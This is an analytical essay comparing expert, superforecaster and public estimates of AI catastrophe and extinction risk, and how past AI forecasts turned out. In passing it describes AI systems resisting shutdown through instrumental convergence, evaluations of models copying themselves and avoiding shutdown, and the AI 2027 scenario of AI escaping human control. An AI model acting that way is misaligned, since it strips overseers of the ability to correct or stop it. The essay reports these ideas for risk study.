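The fields' forecasts diverged when respondents had to assume rapid progress and look further ahead. Economists then expected the economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while AI experts expected 5.3%. Karger and colleagues still found the differences between groups small compared with the disagreement within them. The median economist thought growth could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7% a year in that scenario. The disagreement was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether such AI would arrive.

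Fields that agree on how likely very capable AI is might still disagree on how likely it would be to cause a catastrophe, and a survey about the pace of progress would not show that disagreement.

### What the panel expects if progress is slow or rapid

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, LEAP asked experts how likely AI is to cause an event in which more than 10% of the people alive (over 800 million) die within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The figures were 1% and 5% for 2050, and 0.08% and 1% for 2030.

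The Institute's announcement gives only one median for all the experts, so it doesn't show whether the fields differ. For example, computer scientists might say 15% in the rapid scenario and economists 3%, or all four fields might say 10%.

The announcement also gives no estimate weighted by how likely each scenario is. If the experts are consistent, that estimate should lie between 2% and 10%, unless they think AI might progress more slowly than in the slow scenario or faster than in the rapid one.

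In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel both thought that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into imposing protections before one that large could happen.

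The panel also estimated the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert put it at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, the median expert attributed about 30% of the risk to AI. Some panellists thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of disaster that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others considered dangers unrelated to AI substantial.

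All three groups thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters' reputation for playing down the dangers of AI comes mostly from their answers about extinction.

### The 2022 tournament

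The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best-known study to have asked specialists in several dangers about AI and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute held it from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median was 3% for AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% for people who study existential risks in general.

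The specialists' forecasts were fairly close to one another and far above the superforecasters'. The AI experts' figure was one and a half times that of the nuclear and biological experts, but about eight times that of the superforecasters. The tournament brought these groups together to exchange arguments and paid bonuses for persuading others. Few people changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some participants later blamed the format, in which written comments could wait more than a week for a reply.

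Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Across all causes, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe, a less extreme outcome, the figures were 20% and 9%.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About half of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who finished were unusually committed. The lightning-strike experiment is another reason for caution about very small probabilities. An employee of the Institute argued that participants would be less easily swayed than the public, since the experts had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had checked this.

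Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts on how much AI will change the world. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the two groups gave nearly identical forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both groups had raised their forecasts since the summer of 2025, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts. It is unclear whether they have also moved closer on extinction, because the mid-2026 announcement on catastrophe includes no separate figure for superforecasters.

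### People who work on the danger

The highest estimates come from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in that field surveyed attendees beforehand, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the average was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

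The organisers warned that most people who attend such a meeting already think the danger deserves attention. Respondents also interpreted the question in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The question did not mention AI, so the 25% also covers nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that could end human control.

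A Delphi study published in June 2026 produced figures for the next five years that look just as alarming. It asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. In a Delphi study, participants answer the same questions several times and see a summary of the group's answers and reasons before each new round. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts came from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and rated the likelihood of harm only for the risks they knew about.

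The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest average, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or developing weapons. That average fell to 12% when the experts assumed that companies and governments would take pragmatic steps to reduce the risk. The main results are sorted by type of risk and do not show whether lawyers, engineers and economists answered differently.

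The Delphi figures are higher than LEAP's, whose median expert gave at most a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, mostly because the two define catastrophe differently. The Delphi study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy or civil rights. LEAP's question about smaller disasters is a closer match because it has the same $100 billion threshold. Its median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, not far from the Delphi figures.

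### Which answers can be compared

| Group | Date | Sample size | Outcome | Time limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | May–June 2026 | not given (339 experts at launch) | AI catastrophe (10% of humanity) | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | not given (339 experts at launch) | AI catastrophe (10% of humanity) | 2100 | 10% |
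| Superforecasters in the tournament | June–October 2022 | about 80 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts in the tournament | June–October 2022 | small | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts in the tournament | June–October 2022 | small | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| General existential-risk experts in the tournament | June–October 2022 | small | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 4.75% |
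| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | a random part of 2,778 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | 100 years | 5% |
| Leaders in existential-risk work | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Delphi experts | September–November 2025 | 34 to 163 for each risk, out of 272 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |

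All the answers are medians except the Delphi figure, which is an average. An average is usually higher than a median on questions like these because a few very high answers raise it. The economists' study is not in the table because it had no question about a catastrophe.

The four tournament rows are the easiest to compare because those people answered the same question in the same months. Comparing the LEAP rows with each other shows how the panel's estimate changes with the speed of progress.

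LEAP's 10% is the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, while the 3% that AI experts gave in 2022 is the chance of extinction, so the two figures don't show that experts have become three times as worried. In the tournament, experts thought a catastrophe from any cause was more than three times as likely as extinction, at 20% against 6%. If the same ratio held for AI, a 10% chance of catastrophe would imply about a 3% chance of extinction, matching the 2022 figure.

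AI researchers and leaders in existential-risk work answered fairly similar questions about extinction or disempowerment over roughly the next century, and the leaders' median was five times as high. Part of the gap comes from the leaders being able to include dangers other than AI. Part may also come from when the surveys were done, because the median in the AI Impacts survey had risen to 10% by December 2024. Neither seems large enough to explain all of it. Other dangers could explain the whole gap only if the leaders believed that most of the danger this century has nothing to do with AI, but several of their comments were about losing control to machines.

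### Whether community matters more than field

The tournament's AI experts differed more from the superforecasters in their estimates than from the nuclear and biological experts, which is the opposite of what we would expect if subject knowledge explained the estimates. The experts and superforecasters also had different social circles. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

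The tournament's participants also tended to give consistently high or consistently low estimates of the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. A general belief that civilisation is fragile might produce that pattern, as might belonging to a community that discusses all these dangers together, but expertise in machine learning would not.

Beliefs about the speed of progress are another possible explanation, since leaders in existential-risk work expect very capable AI much sooner. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century, with a median date of 2050 if it does, although their definition left out physical work and so should have been easier to meet. But beliefs about speed cannot fully explain the difference. Among the 59 leaders, those who expected AGI sooner gave only slightly higher estimates of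 the risk, and differences in dates accounted for about 6% of the variation. LEAP's experts also gave a median of only 10% when told to assume rapid progress, though that figure excludes disempowerment without mass death.

Some evidence suggests, however, that community matters as little as field to forecasts of the pace of AI progress. In LEAP's first surveys, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited. Murphy and colleagues reduced these respondents' weight to match their share of the invitations and saw no meaningful change in the overall results. If all of them had given above-median forecasts, the adjustment would have moved the median from about the 69th to the 58th percentile of everyone else's answers, which should have been noticeable. If community does affect estimates of risk, the reason is probably that its members judge the consequences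 of advanced AI differently.

The comparison is also partly circular. LEAP counted people as affiliated with effective altruism if their work focused on AI safety or existential risk, even if they had no other connection to the movement. Few people take such jobs unless they think the danger is serious. A high estimate may therefore be why someone joined the community, and the surveys cannot separate this from any influence the community has on its members.

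In the available figures, community seems to predict extinction estimates better than field does, but the figures come from small groups in a single 2022 tournament and from a meeting that attracted people who were already worried. A proper test would compare economists with computer scientists inside the community, and then outside it. The Forecasting Research Institute could run this test with data it already has. It recorded panellists' fields and ties to effective altruism when it built LEAP, and in 2026 it asked the panel about catastrophe.

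## Who has studied the question, and who chose to

People who work on AI safety may be far more worried than other researchers because they have learned something from the arguments that their colleagues have missed. But if they were already worried when they chose the work, their years of study are weaker evidence of the danger than a novice might think.

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, argues that differences in knowledge explain much of the disagreement. Field e-mailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning and got 111 answers. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

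Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, half from machine learning and half from AI safety. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with almost any goal. For example, a system built to find new drugs and one built to make money would both fail if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent it. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but this is a mistake, because another 16% knew a little about it and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name.

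Opinions fell into two clusters. Respondents who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to believe that people could always switch it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People with the tool view knew less of the safety vocabulary, while the most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning.

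Overall, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the body of the paper gives 77%). But 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least about a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Someone can want colleagues to think about a danger and still find the warnings exaggerated.

Field infers that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety research than from rejecting it, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The paper's averages suggest that only seven or eight safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because they use it at work, answered these questions. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged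 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Because their opinions were so far from everyone else's, these few people could produce much of the weak correlation, and Field does not report the correlation without them.

The much larger AI Impacts survey gives less reason to think that worry depends on study. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines, and had at most talked about them in a few conversations, gave the same 5% median. So researchers can arrive at 5% without having read any of the safety literature. This doesn't show whether reading it would raise their estimate, and two groups with the same round-number median can still differ a good deal in their other answers.

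### What selection does without any learning

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young AI researchers are already worried about extinction and 800 are not. Safety work appeals more to the worried, so 10% of them go into it, compared with 1% of the rest. That makes

200 × 10% = 20 worried entrants
800 × 1% = 8 unworried entrants

and 20 of the 28 entrants, or 71%, are worried before their first day at work. Only 20% of the original thousand were. A survey of safety researchers would find an alarmed field even if nobody in it had learned anything.

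The same arithmetic can make AI developers look unworried as a group. If 1% of the worried and 10% of the unworried take jobs developing the most capable models, the developers will include 2 worried people and 80 unworried ones, so only about 2% will be worried. A journalist who polled both fields could easily write that people who study the danger fear it and people who understand the technology don't, even though both groups came from the same thousand people and no one had changed their mind.

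Sebastian Mallaby told Yascha Mounk in an interview that DeepMind's two scientific founders, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, met at a lecture on safety, and that the founders of OpenAI and then of Anthropic each set out to be safer than the companies before them. Some of the best-known builders of AI were therefore worried before they built anything. When one of them warns about AI today, a listener cannot assume that the work caused the alarm.

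Other builders may also be calm for reasons besides the evidence. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger recalls knowing the arguments about power-seeking AI before the deep-learning boom of 2012 and assuming that researchers had good reasons not to worry about them. After ten years in the field, Krueger concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. This is one person's impression, and Krueger is among the worried, but it is a reminder that a field's silence on a subject may only mean that few people in it have examined the subject.

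The 20 worried entrants may still be right, and they may have had excellent reasons at the start. But selection removes the extra weight a listener might give to the figure of 71%, because it comes from a sample of the original 200 worried people, while the 800 who disagreed have mostly gone elsewhere. People who changed their minds after entering would provide better evidence. If six of the eight unworried entrants became worried within a few years, and only two of the 20 worried ones were reassured, that would suggest they had learned something from the work. Researchers would also have to track down those who left, since people who stop believing in a danger have less reason to keep working on it. Neither Field nor AI Impacts followed individuals in this way.

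### Whether hearing the arguments changes minds

Field's survey included a small experiment. A computer assigned each respondent one of four short readings at random, so prior interest could not determine who read what. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on why AI may not do what people want. The second was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the third was an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general. The fourth, a WIRED article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI, served as a baseline. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance, and the readings had similar effects. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect, but five minutes of reading was evidently not enough to persuade the sceptics.

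*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how people's estimates of the risk changed after an hour with Nate Soares at Harvard in March 2026. Soares co-wrote both the paper and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. So newcomers do respond to the arguments, at least on the day and when they have chosen to attend. But before Soares spoke, people who had read a great deal about the subject gave no noticeably higher estimates than people who had read little, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that study makes people worry.

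### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the most thorough attempt to find out whether the two sides simply don't know each other's arguments. It was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, and it ran in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the wider effective altruism community.

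The sceptics first read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. Between calls they argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

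Rosenberg and colleagues mainly asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
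| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap barely changed. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

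Ignorance does not explain why these sceptics kept their views, since they had spent two working weeks on the opposing case and could summarise it well. That counts against Field's explanation, though less than it may seem to, because anyone the arguments had already persuaded during the 2022 tournament would have given an estimate above 1% and could not have joined as a sceptic. The study shows that informed people can remain unpersuaded, but it does not show how many of Field's respondents would change their minds after 80 hours of reading.

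Failure to converge is also common in projects of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed 29 scholars who had completed 13 such projects on various subjects. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and the other 41% said it was complicated.

The table shows that both sides expected very capable AI this century but disagreed about what would follow. The concerned participants expected AI to go far beyond human ability soon afterwards, and thought it more likely to develop goals that could lead to extinction. They also had less faith in society's response. Sceptics thought killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. The two groups' estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were fairly close, partly because that question included large falls in population and well-being as well as extinction.

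These expectations came from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought first of the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* sees the same division among machine-learning researchers, so it doesn't simply separate AI specialists from forecasters.

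One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group needs longer arguments because it predicts a break with history, while sceptics can just point out that nothing similar has happened before. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the excuse for them, and that the concerned group's argument had failed to persuade people selected for accurate forecasting. The reply has some force, but superforecasters earned their reputation on short-run questions.

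No question that events will settle by 2030 looked likely to end the dispute. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. To illustrate the effect of the better questions, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some worrying event. If the event happened, the sceptic's estimate would rise to about 3.4%, still lower than that of nearly everyone in the concerned group. If it didn't, the estimate would fall to 0.4%.

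Members of both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this more likely reflects trust in the peers' reasoning than a wish to fit in. Either way, the eleven people in each group do not amount to eleven independent opinions.

### Which knowledge is relevant

Some people who comment on AI risk are obviously outside their field. The Prindle Institute (2023) mentions James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, who, when asked about the danger, said he had warned everyone in 1984. Readers are less likely to notice when a machine-learning researcher makes claims about virology, because the subject is still AI and the researcher's title still seems relevant.

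If AI could help create a deadly virus, the people who build models know best whether a system could design one. Biologists know whether the design would work outside a computer and how much laboratory skill it would take to make. Security specialists can judge how easily someone could steal the model or get around its safeguards, and epidemiologists can estimate how far the disease would spread. For a nuclear catastrophe, the most important expert might be someone who has worked in a command centre and knows what officers do when a warning looks false. Forecasters know none of this in depth, but they have practice in combining the probabilities of uncertain steps.

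Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that AI can design such a virus is 50%, the chance that someone then releases it is 20%, and the chance that it kills most of humanity is 10%. Multiplying these gives 1%. Even the best machine-learning researcher could correct only the first figure, and raising it to 100% would only double the result, to 2%. A biologist who showed that the last figure should be 1% would cut the result tenfold, to 0.1%.

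Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, made a similar complaint in the dispute of autumn 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Talking Points Memo reports his argument that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who likewise objects that the news treats people in the industry as the experts and labels critics sceptics.

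Insiders could reply that they don't need to name the route. Someone playing a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them, and a system far more capable than any human might find a method that no biologist has considered. This argument works if a winning method exists. In chess one usually does against a weak player, but it is less clear that any amount of intelligence could reach all eight billion people, including those in remote places, which is what the sceptics in the collaboration doubted.

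Marcus's objection also applies to machine-learning researchers who put the risk near zero, since they know no more about pathogens than the researchers who are afraid. The closest available second opinion from the fields Marcus has in mind comes from the few nuclear and biological experts in the 2022 tournament. They did not dismiss the danger, and their estimates were not far below the AI experts'.

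Specialists' knowledge still counts when they can check parts of a prediction. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes too far in such cases when it suggests that we might give a doctor's and an eight-year-old's predictions of the apocalypse equal weight, even though the doctor reads a scan better. Insiders can also report some things that outsiders cannot see. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would soon do, but found the account of how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think about the danger plausible and disconcerting. A listener can trust an engineer's account of what happens inside a company more readily than the same engineer's estimate of the probability that everyone will die.

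### Closeness and certainty

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, offers a reason to be careful with speakers who sound very sure. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argued that confidence in a technology is greatest among people at a middle distance from it, who manage, buy or promote it and hear about the results but not the difficulties. People who build and test it know where its results are shaky, while people far away from it, including its opponents, may distrust it altogether. The title refers to the dip in uncertainty at that middle distance.

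O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports this idea for AI, with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology, but their published results don't establish it. They report a wide range of hopes and fears, but not how sure each person was, and people who disagree can all be certain. They also asked how much of each respondent's job involved AI, but didn't compare the answers of those who worked with it more and those who worked with it less.

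Two computer scientists are conspicuous exceptions, and Field uses both as examples of extreme views. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. The Harvard event fits MacKenzie's pattern a little better, since the people who had known little about the subject gained the most confidence during the evening, about 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. But MacKenzie was writing about whether a technology works as its makers say. A researcher may be rightly unsure why a model gives strange answers and still know no more than anyone else about what its successors will do in 2050.

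If the people closest to AI are more uncertain, that doesn't make the danger smaller. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* points out that real uncertainty about whether AI is safe should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. The claim that nobody can know is as good a reason to doubt LeCun's estimate of zero as it is to doubt Yampolskiy's 99%.

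## How well past AI forecasts turned out

Even a reader with no technical knowledge can now compare many forecasts about the mid-2020s with what happened, which isn't yet possible for claims about 2050. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. People who worry about AI have often come closer, though some of them expected faster progress than occurred.

### The scores from 2022

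By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, and its organisers scored them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that specialists and superforecasters alike had thought the eventual AI results unlikely:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
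| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better than the superforecasters. They thought the Olympiad result 3.7 times as probable as the superforecasters did, so it favours their view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results were independent. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so a combined ratio of about 3 to 1 is more reasonable.

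Over the full set of questions, the specialists lost their lead and were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, with the specialists further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists expect a lot from the technologies they know, which would explain why they did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on hydrogen.

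The typical member of each group did no better than two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. This was a weak test, because few questions had been settled and most of those were not about AI.

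### Newer forecasts

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Murphy and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that experts and superforecasters both gave about a 20% chance for 2030.

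On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

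Even after Navier–Stokes was solved, few people expected another Millennium problem to follow so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that superforecasters had given a 10% chance of this happening by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

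The panel's question is still formally open because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. The institute has not decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann proof, and its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules may therefore explain some of the panel's caution about 2030. But the median expert also gave 10% for 2027, which the two-year wait made almost impossible, so many panellists had probably not read the rules and were forecasting the mathematics. Judged on the mathematics, their forecasts put a solution years too late.

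One surprise doesn't prove a 20% forecast wrong, since events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But the panel's programming forecasts missed in the same direction. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of very hard coding problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% meant solving five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, so the leap was smaller than it looks.

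The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, more than four-fifths of the way from the earlier record to the median expert's year-end forecast.

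METR's latest update came out on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on METR's original chart at four months. Extrapolating from the May figure at that pace puts the time horizon past eight hours in October, a level the median expert did not expect until 2030, and at about 12 hours by the end of December.

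The exact number of hours is not very reliable anyway. METR (2026) acknowledged early in the year that its tests contained relatively few tasks the newest models could not do. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found the doubling time robust, but calculated that a plausible error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so the same tenfold increase can represent different amounts of progress.

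### A worried group's forecasts for 2025

A group with more alarming views made better forecasts over a single year. The research group Epoch AI helped score a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through X and an AI newsletter, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

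| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
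| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall. The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, partly because the survey supplied an outdated starting value. Epoch AI put the correct starting value at around $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

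So people with a high p(doom) can be good at forecasting AI's abilities, and a listener should not dismiss them as fantasists. But among them, those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

### Warnings and promises that missed their dates

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have since cited the episode as a false alarm. OpenAI did overrate the danger of that model, but it had presented the delay as a precaution, not a prediction that misuse would occur. Because its warning gave no probability or date, it is hard to score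 as right or wrong.

*AI 2027* is easier to evaluate. The AI Futures Project published this scenario, in which AI automates AI research and then escapes human control, in April 2025. Commenters on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, soon noticed that progress was slower than the scenario predicted. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, but the best model scored about 75%. By the end of the year, the best score was still only 80.9%. One of the scenario's curves also put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but the longest METR had measured was still below that in May 2026.

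Yet the people behind the scenario did well in the 2025 survey. Three staff members who shared their results ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Each did worst on a question where they had overestimated progress.

Whether AI is now ahead of or behind the scenario depends on the measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI to argue that the length of real work tasks AI can handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi cites a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, which he says is several months ahead of the scenario. The two findings are compatible, because a company can speed up its research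 with AI that still fails at long, messy assignments.

Heads of AI companies have a mixed record too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told an interviewer in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year or within two years, but it did not. When METR tested models in November 2026 by having them design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was far too early for the software industry as a whole, but he had not made clear whose code he meant.

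Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did much better. At the beginning of 2025 he said his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. The Navier–Stokes solution came only a couple of months later than that, though from OpenAI. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, wondered whether the remark was hyperbole but gave it more weight than anything else in his forecast. His 40% for 2030 was twice the panel's median. Anyone who dismissed the remark because Hassabis had a commercial interest would have ignored one of the best clues available.

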